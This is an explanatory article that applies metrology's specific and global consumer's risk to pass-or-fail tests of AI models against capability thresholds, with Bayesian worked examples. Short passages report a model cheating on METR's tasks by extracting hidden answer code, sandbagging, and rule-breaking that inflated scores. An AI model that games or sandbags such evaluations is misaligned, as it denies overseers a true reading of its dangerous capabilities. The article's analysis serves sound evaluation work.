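# Specific and global consumer's risk when an AI model is tested against a capability threshold

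## Pass or fail decisions from an uncertain measurement

Specific and global consumer's risk are two probabilities from metrology, the science of measurement. Both concern tests that pass an item that is actually over a permitted limit. Specific consumer's risk is the probability that a particular item, having passed, is over the limit. Global consumer's risk is the probability, before any testing, that an item drawn from a population will be over the limit and also pass. Metrologists apply these ideas to things like resistors and samples of waste water. AI developers now face the same kind of decision when they test each new model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and choose its safeguards based on the result.

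The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, describes a close case. One of Anthropic's capability thresholds, an early checkpoint for autonomy, is the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. To test for this, Anthropic gave the model 45 programming problems that looked like more than an hour's work each. The test's threshold was an average success rate above 50% over ten trials. Opus 4.5 solved 21 of the 45 (47%), and two more would have put it over half.

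The result on a suite of small AI research tasks was even closer to the threshold. Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 would let it confidently rule out a more serious capability, fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The model scored 0.604. Anthropic still concluded that the model lacked the capability, partly because none of the 18 staff members in an internal survey believed the model had it.

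These margins are small next to the noise one would expect. If the 45 programming problems were a random draw from all problems of their kind, luck in the draw alone would give the success rate a standard deviation of up to 7 percentage points. The gap to the threshold was about 3. (Anthropic did not draw the problems at random, so this is only a guide to scale.)

When a test is used to decide whether a model is dangerous, a "pass" means that someone has judged the model to be below the capability threshold. A low score therefore leads to a pass, whereas in most AI testing a model passes by solving the task.

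Developers make such judgements with each major release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, reports that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's finding in November that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached it and GPT-6.2 Sol had not. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, gives the company's judgement, held "with some uncertainty", that the model could not stand in for the rare experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons. Metrologists have a method for quantifying such uncertainty, at least when the problem is simple enough.

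### The guide to conformity assessment

No measurement is exact. *An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) lists the usual causes of error as the limits of the instrument, the conditions around it and the measuring procedure. A small error can reverse a pass or fail decision only when the measured value is close to the threshold.

Conformity assessment means checking whether something meets a stated requirement. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (Bilson, Cox and colleagues, 2025) describes how a check based on a measurement turns a quantity into one of two labels, conforming or non-conforming. The international guide to doing this is JCGM 106:2012, from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), a member of the committee, reproduces the full text in *Evaluation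 of measurement data* (2012). The guide is a companion to the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM), the accepted framework for working out how uncertain a measurement is. JCGM 106 covers the next step, which is using the uncertain result to decide whether the requirement is met.

The guide applies only to items with a single measurable property that can be expressed as one number and is defined tightly enough to have essentially one true value. One or two fixed limits must define the permitted values, and the tester must be able to express knowledge of the property as a probability distribution. The item is then either conforming or non-conforming, and the tester decides whether to accept or reject it. One of the committee's examples is a rule that industrial waste water may contain no more than 10 nanograms of mercury per litre. An AI capability threshold is also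 an upper limit, so low readings pass. The guide does not cover where to set the limits, which the committee regards as a business or policy decision.

Within this scope, the committee set out to solve two problems in choosing which readings should pass. The first concerns specific risk: how to give a single measured item a desired probability of conforming. The second concerns global risk: how to keep confidence acceptable on average when a tester measures many items of nominally the same kind.

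### True values, readings and Bayes' theorem

The true value of a property, *Y*, is the value that fits the property's definition. Nobody observes *Y* directly. The tester gets a measured value, *Y*ₘ, which differs from *Y* by an unknown error. The standard uncertainty is the likely size of that error, expressed as a standard deviation. If errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, about two-thirds of measured values fall within one standard uncertainty of the true value and about 95% within two.

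JCGM 106 uses "standard uncertainty" for the spread of the tester's beliefs about *Y* after the measurement. This can be narrower than the scatter of the instrument's readings if the tester already knew something about the item. The two coincide when the tester knew little beforehand. Below, the measurement uncertainty *u*ₘ means the scatter of readings around the true value.

The tolerance limit, *T*, is the highest permitted true value. For an AI model this is the capability threshold, and a model whose true capability is at or below *T* conforms, whatever the test showed. True capability can't be observed directly, so the pass or fail decision uses an acceptance limit, *A*, which is the highest measured value that still earns a pass. The two limits are easy to confuse because the most common practice, known as simple acceptance, sets them equal. A cautious tester can set *A* below *T*,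 leaving a guard band of width *w* = *T* − *A* to allow for measurement uncertainty. The decision rule is the written statement of how measurement uncertainty enters the decision. For a capability test with a single upper limit, applying the rule means choosing *A*, then passing the model if the measured value *Y*ₘ ≤ *A* and failing it otherwise.

What remains is to get from a reading to a belief about the true value. Let η stand for any possible value of *Y*, and ηₘ for the reading that the test gave. The prior, g₀(η), is the probability distribution for *Y* before the test. Testers often base it on earlier measurements of similar items. The likelihood, h(ηₘ | η), describes the instrument: it gives the probability density of the reading ηₘ if the true value were η. The posterior, g(η | ηₘ), is the distribution for *Y* after the tester has taken the reading into account. Bayes' theorem connects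 them:

g(η | ηₘ) = C · g₀(η) · h(ηₘ | η)

The probability of each possible true value after the test (the posterior) is proportional to its probability before the test (the prior) multiplied by the probability of the reading if that value were true (the likelihood). The constant C = 1 / ∫ g₀(η) h(ηₘ | η) dη makes the posterior probabilities add up to one. If the prior is very broad compared with the scatter of the test, the posterior is nearly the rescaled likelihood and depends almost entirely on the reading. If the test is rough, the posterior still depends much on the prior.

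### The four outcomes

A binary decision about an item in one of two states can turn out in four ways.

| | Score at or below *A*: the model passes | Score above *A*: the model fails |
|---|---|---|
| **True capability at or below *T*** | Right pass | False fail |
| **True capability over *T*** | False pass | Right fail |

Metrologists call the two errors false acceptance and false rejection. A false acceptance often harms the consumer, who relies on the item being fit for its purpose, so its probability is called consumer's risk. The probability of a false rejection is called producer's risk, because that error often harms a producer who cannot sell a good item.

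The terms "consumer's risk" and "producer's risk" are a slightly loose fit for AI models. A false pass may harm people who do not use the model, such as the victims of an attack planned with its help. A false fail causes delay and unneeded safeguards, which mostly burden the developer and its customers. In the cases above, the producer also ran the test and wrote the decision rule, which would be unusual in testing for mercury.

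Metrologists also call false acceptance a false positive, but anyone who thinks of a capability test as an alarm for danger would call the same event a false negative. The term "false pass" avoids this confusion.

When the tester decides, nobody can tell which outcome has occurred, because *Y* is hidden. The tester can only calculate the probability of a false pass, which depends on whether it is calculated for this model or for models in general.

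### Where an AI evaluation fits the scheme and where it does not

| Element | Waste water | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Item | A sample of water | A model, with the tools and prompts it runs on |
| Property, *Y* | Mercury concentration | Capability in one domain |
| Tolerance limit, *T* | 10 ng per litre | Capability threshold |
| Instrument | Laboratory procedure | Tasks, surrounding software and grader |
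| Measured value, *Y*ₘ | Laboratory reading | Score |
| Prior | Earlier samples | Earlier models, trends, expert judgement |

Most rows of the table involve some difficulty. The first is that testing does not directly produce a single number for capability. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by the AI security company Irregular, proposes a way to calculate one. Testers run tasks at graded levels of difficulty, several times each, and plot the success rate against difficulty. They pick a success rate in advance, say 10%, and find the difficulty at which the curve crosses it. Irregular acknowledges that this discards information but argues that decisions often need one number. Choosing 50% instead of 10% would give the same model a lower capability level. Some developers do not use a single number. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the judgement on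 novel weapons is based on a portfolio of evaluations and on specific weaknesses that the model shared with an earlier one.

The requirement of one true value causes a deeper problem, because the test itself partly defines the capability. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of software task, in hours of human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model that METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, well outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. The three estimates use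 different definitions of being able to do a task, so running more trials would not make them agree. METR regarded none of them as robust. It still judged that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which acted as a prior.

Capability thresholds also tend to be stated in words rather than as test scores. Nobody has established which score on Anthropic's research suite corresponds to the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher". Anthropic conservatively chose 0.6 as a score below which it could rule the capability out, which makes 0.6 an acceptance limit with a guard band of unknown width. If the choice was sound, the capability threshold lies somewhere above 0.6. A score over 0.6 required closer scrutiny rather than meaning a fail, so the decision rule had a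 third outcome that the binary scheme leaves out.

Tools and prompting matter as much as the tasks. The Frontier Model Forum's report on industry practice, *Frontier Capability Assessments*, lists as a good practice checking whether a low score reflects limited ability or something else, such as a refusal to answer or deliberate underperformance ("sandbagging"). Better software around a model can increase what it is able to do. Most participants in Anthropic's staff survey would rather have given up Opus 4.5 than Claude Code, the program through which they used it. A model that passes with one set of tools may therefore be over the threshold with another. Prompting can also inflate scores. Anthropic stopped relying on two versions of a code-optimisation task because its prompting often led the model to break the rules, which produced spuriously high scores. Such errors shift scores in one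 direction instead of scattering them, and JCGM 106 assumes that the tester has already corrected for all recognised significant errors of this kind.

Bilson and colleagues point out that the GUM does not deal with the uncertainty of labels. Many AI tests begin with labels, because a grader marks each attempt as a success or a failure. The usual methods can handle the average of these marks, but any mistakes the grader makes will affect that average.

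### A running example

The following example sets these difficulties aside and uses invented figures to keep the mathematics simple. A test measures capability on a scale where the capability threshold is *T* = 100. Before the test, the evaluators' beliefs about the model's true capability *Y* follow a normal distribution with mean 90 and standard deviation 10, so they think the probability that *Y* lies between 80 and 100 is about two-thirds. The test has no systematic error, and its random errors are normal with a standard uncertainty of *u*ₘ = 5, so a model with a true capability of 100 would score between 95 and 105 about two-thirds of the time. The evaluators choose the acceptance limit *A*, which is 100 under simple acceptance and lower with a guard band.

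Suppose the model scores 95. True capabilities of 90 and 100 are both five points from that score, so their likelihoods are equal and the test alone gives no reason to prefer either. But the prior density at 90 is about 1.65 times the density at 100, so by Bayes' theorem the posterior density is also about 1.65 times as high at 90. If the evaluators had started with a prior centred on 110, with the same spread, the posterior density after a score of 95 would have been about 4.5 times as high at 100 as at 90.

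## The probability that one passed model is over the threshold

JCGM 106 defines specific consumer's risk as the "probability that a particular accepted item is non-conforming". In this case, the item is an AI model that passed the test, and non-conforming means that it is over the threshold. The definition doesn't specify whether to calculate the probability from the item's measured value or only from the fact that it passed, but the guide's formula uses the measured value.

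The formula starts from the conformance probability, which is the posterior probability that true capability is at or below the threshold, P(*Y* ≤ *T* | ηₘ). Specific consumer's risk is the remainder:

specific consumer's risk = 1 − P(*Y* ≤ *T* | ηₘ), for a score ηₘ ≤ *A*

The acceptance limit *A* appears only in the condition on the right. Changing *A* changes which models pass, but it doesn't change the probability that a model that scored 95 is over the threshold.

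### From a score to a probability

In the running example, the prior has mean *y*₀ = 90 and standard deviation *u*₀ = 10, and the test has standard uncertainty *u*ₘ = 5. Bayes' theorem multiplies the two normal curves. Each is the exponential of a squared distance, so the exponent of the product is −½ times this sum:

(η − *y*₀)² / *u*₀² + (ηₘ − η)² / *u*ₘ²

It helps to write the sum in terms of precision, which is one divided by the squared standard deviation. The prior has precision *w*₀ = 1/*u*₀² and the test has precision *w*ₘ = 1/*u*ₘ². Completing the square then gives

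(*w*₀ + *w*ₘ)(η − *y*)² + terms without η, where *y* = (*w*₀*y*₀ + *w*ₘηₘ) / (*w*₀ + *w*ₘ)

The terms without η only affect the constant in Bayes' theorem. The posterior is therefore another normal curve, with mean *y* and standard deviation

*u* = 1/√(*w*₀ + *w*ₘ) = *u*₀*u*ₘ / √(*u*₀² + *u*ₘ²)

The posterior mean is an average of the prior mean and the score, weighted by their precisions. Because the precisions add, the posterior is narrower than both the prior and the scatter of the test.

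The prior has a precision of 0.01 and the score has a precision of 0.04, so the score gets four-fifths of the weight. The posterior mean is 18 + 0.8ηₘ and the posterior standard deviation is about 4.47. A model that scores 95 has a posterior mean of 94, which is 6 points or 1.34 standard deviations below the threshold. A normal distribution has 9% of its probability more than 1.34 standard deviations above its mean, so the specific consumer's risk is 9%.

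The table gives the risk for three scores, assuming each earns a pass. "Prior ignored" means that the evaluators knew so little beforehand that the score is their best estimate, with a standard uncertainty of 5. The last column uses a more pessimistic prior with the same spread.

| Score | Prior ignored | Prior mean 90 | Prior mean 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 33% | 67% |
| 95 | 16% | 9% | 33% |
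| 90 | 2.3% | 1.3% | 9% |

Raising the prior mean by 20 points has the same effect on the risk as raising the score by 5.

The posterior standard deviation is 4.47 whatever the score, so a surprising result doesn't make the evaluators less sure, which is dangerous in AI testing. Before the test, they expected a score of about 90, give or take 11. If the model scored 50, the formula would put its capability near 58 and the risk at practically zero. But a score that low should make the evaluators suspect a cause other than low ability, such as refusals or sandbagging. The formula leaves out such causes, so the risk it gives is lowest for unexpectedly low scores, where evaluators have the most reason to suspect them.

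### Guard bands

Evaluators can also calculate the acceptance limit *A* from the highest risk they will accept. For every passed model to have a specific consumer's risk of at most 5%, the posterior mean must be at least 1.645 posterior standard deviations below the threshold. Solving 100 − (18 + 0.8*A*) = 1.645 × 4.47 gives *A* ≈ 93.3, a guard band of 6.7 points. If they ignore the prior, the limit is 100 − 1.645 × 5 ≈ 91.8.

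For any normal prior and normal errors, the width of the guard band is

*w* = *k* *u*ₘ √(1 + *r*) − *r*(*T* − *y*₀), where *r* = *u*ₘ²/*u*₀²

and *k* is the number of standard deviations that matches the cap. The first term allows for uncertainty. The second is a credit for a prior mean below the threshold, worth 2.5 points here. With a prior mean of 110 it becomes a penalty of the same size, and the acceptance limit drops to 88.3.

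With no prior, the guard band is *k* times *u*ₘ. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), a guide from the United Kingdom's accreditation body for laboratories, gives *k* as 1.28 for a cap of 10%, 1.645 for 5%, 2.33 for 1% and 3.09 for 0.1%. Making the cap fifty times stricter, from 5% to 0.1%, therefore less than doubles the guard band. This assumes that errors are normally distributed even far from the centre, which a small set of test runs cannot confirm.

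Guard bands can fail models that conform. With the limit at 93.3, a model that scores 94 fails, although the probability that it conforms is about 94%. This probability that a fail is wrong, given the model's own score, is the specific producer's risk. A 5% cap always means that a model that only just fails is almost 95% likely to conform. The mathematics does not determine whether that risk is too high. *Assessment of Conformity, Decision Rules and Risk Analysis* (Phillips and Krystek, 2014) treats this as a business decision, since the relative cost of the two errors depends on the product.

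A well-known rule sets the guard band at two standard uncertainties. JCGM 106 gives it as the default in ISO 14253-1, a standard for checking manufactured parts and measuring equipment against their specifications. In the running example, the rule puts the acceptance limit at 90. If the evaluators ignore the prior and use a normal distribution, a model that scores exactly 90 has a 2.3% probability of being over the threshold, because its estimated capability is two standard deviations below it. The probability is lower for lower scores (0.13% at 85), so it is at most 2.3% for any passed model.

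The 2.3% maximum depends on ignoring the prior. With the prior centred on 90, the risk at the same acceptance limit is 1.3%, and with the prior centred on 110 it is 9%. Evaluators with good reason to expect a dangerous model can't rely on the 2.3% maximum.

The standard's current edition, ISO's *Geometrical product specifications (GPS)* (2017), replaces the default factor of two with a default conformance probability of 95%, as the Bureau of Indian Standards explains in its adoption of the text. For a single upper limit and normal errors, this change narrows the guard band from 2 to 1.645 standard uncertainties and raises the maximum risk from 2.3% to 5%.

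These figures are easy to confuse because an interval of two standard uncertainties either side of a reading is known as a 95% interval. About 5% of the probability lies outside it, but only the part above the interval counts towards a false pass. If the interval lies entirely below the threshold, the risk is at most 5% for any shape of distribution, and about half that for a normal one. If the interval crosses the threshold, a reader who doesn't know the shape can't tell whether the risk is at most 5%. For example, a score of 91, with the prior ignored, has a 95% interval from about 81 to 101, but its risk is only 3.6%.

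All these figures treat *u*ₘ as known. Evaluators usually estimate it from repeated runs, and an estimate from few runs may be too low. The standard correction replaces the normal curve with the wider *t*-distribution. In a JCGM 106 example, a laboratory testing farm animals for a banned steroid has estimated its uncertainty from ten samples, which raises the factor for 95% confidence from 1.645 to 1.83. In the running example, with the prior ignored, that would widen the guard band from 8.2 to 9.2 points. UKAS shows that with only four runs, a margin of 1.96 standard uncertainties gives a conformance probability of 92.8% instead of 97.5%, so the risk almost triples.

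### Simple acceptance

Under simple acceptance, a model that scores exactly 100 passes. If the evaluators ignore the prior, there is a 50% probability that the model is above the threshold. This also happens with physical measurements. In one of UKAS's examples, the surface roughness of a material may be at most 1.9 and the standard uncertainty is 0.05. The probability that the true roughness is over the limit is 2.3% for a reading of 1.8, 16% for 1.85 and 50% for 1.9.

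With a pessimistic prior, a model that passes under simple acceptance can have more than a 50% chance of being over the threshold, although people often cite 50% as the worst case. For example, with a prior mean of 110, a model that scores 100 has a 67% chance of being over the threshold, and simple acceptance still passes it.

UKAS objects to simple acceptance for a different reason, which is that the rule ignores measurement uncertainty. In the running example, a score of 95 passes whether the test's standard uncertainty is 1, 5 or 20 points. With the prior ignored, the risk is practically zero at 1 point, 16% at 5 points and 40% at 20 points. UKAS therefore counts simple acceptance as a valid decision rule only if the uncertainty is constrained in some way, such as by a maximum value agreed in advance.

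### When the test counts successes

In many AI tests, the model tries a set of dangerous tasks and the result is the number it succeeds at. A normal curve describes such results badly when there are few trials or the success rate is low. Göb, Uhlig and Colson (2024) adapt JCGM 106 to factory inspection, where an inspector counts defective items in a sample to judge whether the share of defects in the whole process is too high. Their formulas apply directly to AI tests, with successes at dangerous tasks replacing defects.

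Let θ be the model's true success rate. The usual prior is a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to θ^(*a*−1) × (1 − θ)^(*b*−1). The parameters *a* and *b* set its shape, and *a* = *b* = 1 makes every success rate equally likely. If the model succeeds in *s* of *n* independent trials, the likelihood is proportional to θ^*s* × (1 − θ)^(*n*−*s*). Multiplying the prior by the likelihood adds the exponents, so the posterior is another Beta distribution with parameters *a* + *s* and *b* + *n* − *s*. Specific consumer's risk is the posterior probability that θ is above the threshold.

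Suppose the threshold is a success rate of 10% and the model fails all of 20 trials. With the uniform prior, the posterior density is 21(1 − θ)²⁰. The probability that the model is over the threshold is the area above 0.1, which is 0.9²¹, or about 11%. Getting this risk below 5% would take 28 trials without a success, and getting it below 1% would take 43.

The risk rises quickly if the model has any successes. One success in 20 gives a risk of 36%, and two give 65%. Two successes in 20 put the measured rate exactly at the 10% threshold, so simple acceptance would pass a model that is probably over it.

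Part of the reason is that the uniform prior implies a 90% probability, before any testing, that the success rate is above 10%. When low rates are likely, Göb and colleagues suggest setting *a* = 1 and choosing *b* to match the expected rate. An expected rate of 10% gives *b* = 9, and the risk after 20 failures falls from 11% to 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. With so few trials, the choice of prior can decide whether the model passes, though how to justify that choice is a separate problem.

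The same method can be applied roughly to Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 21 of 45 programming problems against a threshold of 50%. If the problems were a random sample of their kind and each counted as one independent trial, a uniform prior would give a 33% probability that the true success rate was above the threshold. Keeping that probability under 5% would require an acceptance limit of 16 problems, so a score of 21 leaves it largely uncertain whether the true rate was above the threshold.

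In factory inspection, too, a pass can be weak evidence that a batch is within the tolerable limit when the rule favours the producer. Göb and colleagues examined the sampling plans in ISO 2859-1, the most common standard for this kind of inspection, for batches of 1,200 items. In one plan, the highest tolerable share of defects is 10%, but a batch passes with up to 14 defects in a sample of 80 (17.5%). They found that when a plan allows this many defects in the sample, a batch that only just passes almost certainly exceeds the tolerable share.

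A model with a true success rate of exactly 10% would fail all 20 trials with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12%. This is close to the 11% above, but it is the probability of the result given the true rate, while specific consumer's risk is the probability, given the result, that the true rate is over the threshold. Another international standard, ISO 3534-2, uses the same name for the first probability. Göb and colleagues consider that one useful for designing a test but useless once the result is in, because nobody knows the true rate. They think the JCGM version is useful only after the result. That seems too strong, since one way to choose an acceptance limit in advance is to cap the JCGM version at 5%, and JCGM 106 covers that use.

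### What the probability is about

A model that scored 100 is either over the threshold or not. The 33% in the running example describes what someone believes about the model given what they know, rather than how often the model is dangerous. JCGM 106 treats such probabilities this way. Two teams with the same score and different priors can therefore report risks of 9% and 33% without either having miscalculated.

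The figure also changes when the evaluators learn something new. Suppose a model scores 95 and passes with a risk of 9%, and the evaluators later find a bug in their software that lowered every score by 3 points. The corrected score is 98 and the risk is 21%, although the model has not changed. Other evidence can lower the risk. Anthropic informally took other evidence into account when it weighed its staff survey alongside the score of 0.604. A published risk figure is hard to interpret without a list of the evidence behind it.

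For the same reason, a cap on specific risk need not match the error rate in practice. UKAS gives the example of a garden shredder meant for branches up to 50 mm thick. The owner measures branches with a calliper that has a standard uncertainty of 5 mm, and wants to shred an oversized one no more than 10% of the time. UKAS ignores the prior and gets an acceptance limit of 43.6 mm. But if every branch were 55 mm thick, about 1% would still measure less than 43.6 mm, and every branch that passed would be oversized.

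## The rate of false passes across a population of models

As the shredder example shows, how often a decision rule makes mistakes depends on which items are tested. Global consumer's risk takes this into account because it concerns "any item chosen at random" (*Risk calculations for conformity assessment in practice*, 2019).

For AI, this means imagining a population of models and drawing an untested one from it. In the running example, the evaluators' prior (mean 90, standard deviation 10) also describes how true capability varies across the population, so about 16% of models are over the threshold of 100. The figures below assume simple acceptance, so a model passes if it scores 100 or less.

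### Building the double integral

A false pass needs two things to happen in the same draw: the model's true capability is above *T*, and its score is at or below *A*. Start with a model whose true capability is η. Its chance of passing is the area under the curve of possible scores up to the acceptance limit:

P(pass | η) = ∫ h(ηₘ | η) dηₘ, for ηₘ from −∞ to *A*

With normal errors, this equals Φ((*A* − η)/*u*ₘ), where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity is less than *x* standard deviations above its mean. A model with a true capability of exactly 100 passes half the time. At 105 the chance is 16%, and at 110 it is 2.3%.

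These chances matter more for capabilities that are common in the population. The next step is therefore to multiply each one by the prior density g₀(η) and add up the results for every capability above the threshold:

global consumer's risk = ∫ g₀(η) [ ∫ h(ηₘ | η) dηₘ ] dη, with η from *T* to ∞ and ηₘ from −∞ to *A*

This is the general formula in JCGM 106, written for a single upper limit. The product g₀(η) h(ηₘ | η) is the joint density of true capability and score. If this density is plotted as a surface, with true capability on one horizontal axis and score on the other, the risk is the volume under the surface over the region of false passes. The integral usually has to be computed numerically. In the running example it is 3.45%.

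Splitting the integral into bands shows where the false passes come from.

| True capability | Share of all models | Chance of passing | False passes, as a share of all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 105 | 9.2% | 33% | 3.06% |
| 105 to 110 | 4.4% | 8% | 0.37% |
| Above 110 | 2.3% | 0.7% | 0.02% |

Almost nine-tenths of the false passes are models less than five points over the threshold. The formula counts a false pass one point over the same as one 20 points over. Two testing programmes with the same global risk could therefore pass models that pose very different levels of danger.

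### A hundred resistors

JCGM 106 illustrates the formula with a factory that makes resistors. Each should have a resistance within 0.2 ohms of 1,500 ohms. Their resistances are normally distributed around 1,500 ohms with a standard deviation of 0.12 ohms, so about 10% fall outside that range. The manufacturer inspects the resistors with an ohmmeter whose standard uncertainty is 0.04 ohms. It accepts only readings within 0.18 ohms of 1,500 ohms, which leaves a guard band of 0.02 ohms on each side.

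The integral gives a global consumer's risk of 1% and a global producer's risk of 7%. Of 100 resistors made, 90 are good, and the inspection accepts 83 of these and rejects 7. It rejects 9 of the 10 bad ones and accepts 1. Inspection therefore cuts the share of bad resistors from 10% of those made to about 1% of the 84 accepted, but 7 of the 16 rejects (44%) were good.

Testers used to find such risks by measuring a large sample, checking the items again with a much more accurate instrument, and counting the accepted ones that were bad. JCGM 106 uses probability distributions instead, so the calculation doesn't require a real collection of tested items. According to the guide, the calculated probabilities will always agree, on average, with the measured frequencies, though this is true only if the distributions are right. The resistor manufacturer could check its distribution with a high-accuracy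 ohmmeter, but AI evaluators have no comparable instrument for a model's true capability.

### Three quantities with one name

The one bad resistor that gets through is about 1% of the 100 made and about 1% of the 84 accepted. It is also 10% of the 10 bad ones. All three percentages have gone by the name "consumer's risk", or something close to it, and in the running example they are further apart. This is what would happen, on average, to 10,000 models:

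| | Conforming | Over the threshold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 7,799 | 345 | 8,144 |
| Fail | 614 | 1,242 | 1,856 |
| Total | 8,413 | 1,587 | 10,000 |

The number of false passes is always 345, but the group to compare it with can vary:

- Global consumer's risk is the share of all models that are over the threshold and pass: 345 of 10,000, or 3.5%. It is also known as the joint risk, because it is the probability of two things happening together.
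- Conditional false accept risk is the share of passed models that are over the threshold: 345 of 8,144, or 4.2%.
- The miss rate is the share of over-threshold models that pass: 345 of 1,587, or 22%.

Two identities link them:

joint risk = (share of models over the threshold) × (miss rate)

joint risk = (share of models that pass) × (conditional false accept risk)

The joint risk is never larger than the conditional false accept risk or the miss rate. It is the expected number of false passes per model tested. Someone who relies on a model because it passed needs the conditional false accept risk, and someone who wants to know how well the test catches dangerous models needs the miss rate.

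Specific risk, unlike any of these, applies to a model with a known score. The probability that a model is over the threshold is 4.2% given only that it passed, and 33% given also that it scored 100.

The table also shows 614 false fails, almost twice the number of false passes, even though simple acceptance has no guard band to favour caution. Göb and colleagues give an identity for this gap: the global consumer's risk minus the global producer's risk equals the share of items that pass minus the share that conform. In this population, more models lie just below the threshold than just above it, so random errors move more models above the threshold than below it.

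In machine learning, the table is called a confusion matrix. *Metrics Related to Confusion Matrix as Tools for Conformity Assessment Decisions* (2023) translates the risks into that field's terms, with a conforming item as the "positive" case. Precision, the share of accepted items that conform, is one minus the conditional false accept risk, or 96% in the running example. Recall, the share of conforming items that pass, is 93%. If a dangerous model is the positive case instead, recall is one minus the miss rate, or 78%. Someone who reads that a capability test has "93% recall" could therefore wrongly conclude that it catches 93% of dangerous models.

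When bad items are rare, the global consumer's risk can be low even though a large share of the bad items pass. In one case in JCGM 106, the tolerance limits are three standard deviations on either side of the mean, so only 0.27% of items are bad. With a rough instrument and no guard band, the global consumer's risk is about 0.1%, which means that more than a third of the bad items pass. With an instrument five times as precise, the global risk falls to about 0.04%, but about 15% of the bad items still pass.

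### How the name came to cover all three

The term "consumer's risk" comes from acceptance sampling, in which inspectors judge a whole batch, or lot, of manufactured goods by a sample. NIST, the US standards institute, gives the example of bullets in the Second World War. Testing every bullet would have left none to ship, but shipping them untested could have been disastrous in battle. Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, had already worked out how to protect buyers with as little inspection as possible. ASQ, an association for quality professionals, credits Dodge and his colleagues at Bell Laboratories with developing the concepts of consumer's risk and producer's risk.

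A buyer would most like a cap on the share of delivered lots that are unsatisfactory, but that share depends partly on how often the producer submits bad lots, which the inspection plan doesn't control. The plan does control the chance that a lot of a given quality passes, and in acceptance sampling, "consumer's risk" came to mean this kind of chance. *Some Fundamental Concepts in Acceptance Sampling* defines it as the probability of accepting product of "some stated undesirable quality".

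This is a miss rate at a single chosen point. For the AI test, it would be 16% if the stated quality were a capability of 105 and 2.3% if it were 110, while the 22% above is an average over all models past the threshold. ISO 3534-2 follows this older usage and, as Göb and colleagues point out, doesn't define a global risk. JCGM 106 states that "consumer's risk" in the quality control literature generally means the global risk. This claim is too broad, since acceptance sampling is a large part of quality control.

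The distinction between the other two quantities dates from the late 1970s, according to NASA's *Estimation and Evaluation of Measurement Decision Risk* (2010), a handbook on testing and calibrating equipment. Specialists realised then that the laboratory looks at everything it tests, while its customer sees only what the laboratory accepts. The handbook calls the joint risk "unconditional false accept risk" and contrasts it with conditional false accept risk. It remarks that it may seem odd that the joint risk remained the default meaning of "consumer's risk", as it doesn't reflect the consumer's perspective, and explains that specialists had grown used to it and were reluctant to accept an alternative.

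NASA's handbook gives the example of a lot of 1,000 items, of which 250 are outside their limits. The test accepts 687 items, including 60 bad ones. The joint risk is 6%, or 60 of the 1,000 items, and the handbook suggests that an unwitting user might find this acceptable. But 8.7% of the items the user receives are bad, and the test has accepted 24% of all the bad items.

NASA says the 8.7% applies only if rejected items stay out of use. If the laboratory repairs them and returns them to service, calculating what the user receives is more complicated. This matters for AI because a developer may release a failed model with stronger safeguards. The share of released models over the threshold is then higher than the share of passed models over it, perhaps by a lot, although the extra safeguards may make the failed models safe to use.

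Recent writing still uses the terms imprecisely. Roberts, in *Simple Acceptance Decisions and Acceptance Risk*, treats consumer risk as another name for the "probability of false acceptance", which could refer to any of the three. The paper on confusion matrices calculates the joint risk but describes consumer risk assessment as giving the probability of buying a defective product, which is the conditional false accept risk.

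### Confusing wording in JCGM 106

JCGM 106 defines global consumer's risk in words that don't clearly match its formula. The definition is the "probability that a non-conforming item will be accepted" based on a future measurement, which reads most naturally as the miss rate, the probability that an item passes given that it is non-conforming. The formula gives the joint risk, the probability that an item is both non-conforming and accepted. In the running example, an evaluator who calculated 3.5% from the formula and reported it in the definition's words would understate the chance of missing a dangerous model by a factor of six. Elsewhere the guide describes global consumer's risk more clearly, as the probability of false acceptance for an item chosen at random from the production process.

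The guide's second worked example has a similar ambiguity. A manufacturer makes ball bearings whose unwanted sideways motion must be less than 2 micrometres. The motion averages 1 micrometre, with a standard deviation of 0.5 micrometres. The guide uses a skewed prior because the motion can't be negative, and about 4.2% of bearings are over the limit. The test has a standard uncertainty of 0.25 micrometres. The manufacturer wants to hold the global consumer's risk to 0.1%, so the guide calculates an acceptance limit of about 1.7 micrometres.

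It describes the 0.1% as "the fraction of non-conforming bearings sold to customers as conforming". That could mean a fraction of the bearings made, of those sold or of the bad ones. Of 1,000 bearings made, about 42 are bad and 1 of these passes, while 75 good ones fail. The bad bearing that passes is 0.1% of those made, 0.11% of the 884 sold and 2.4% of the bad ones. To let through only 0.1% of the bad bearings, a manufacturer would need a much wider guard band.

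The formula for the producer's risk gives a share of all bearings produced, so a risk of 7.5% means that about 75 of every 1,000 bearings produced are good but fail inspection. The guide wrongly interprets it as about 75 good bearings in every 1,000 that fail. Only about 116 of every 1,000 produced fail, 75 good and 41 bad, so about 65% of the rejects are good. A manufacturer who believed the guide would throw away the rejects, thinking that almost all of them were bad. The resistor example avoids this mistake by counting the 7 good resistors among the 16 rejected.

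### When the population moves past the threshold

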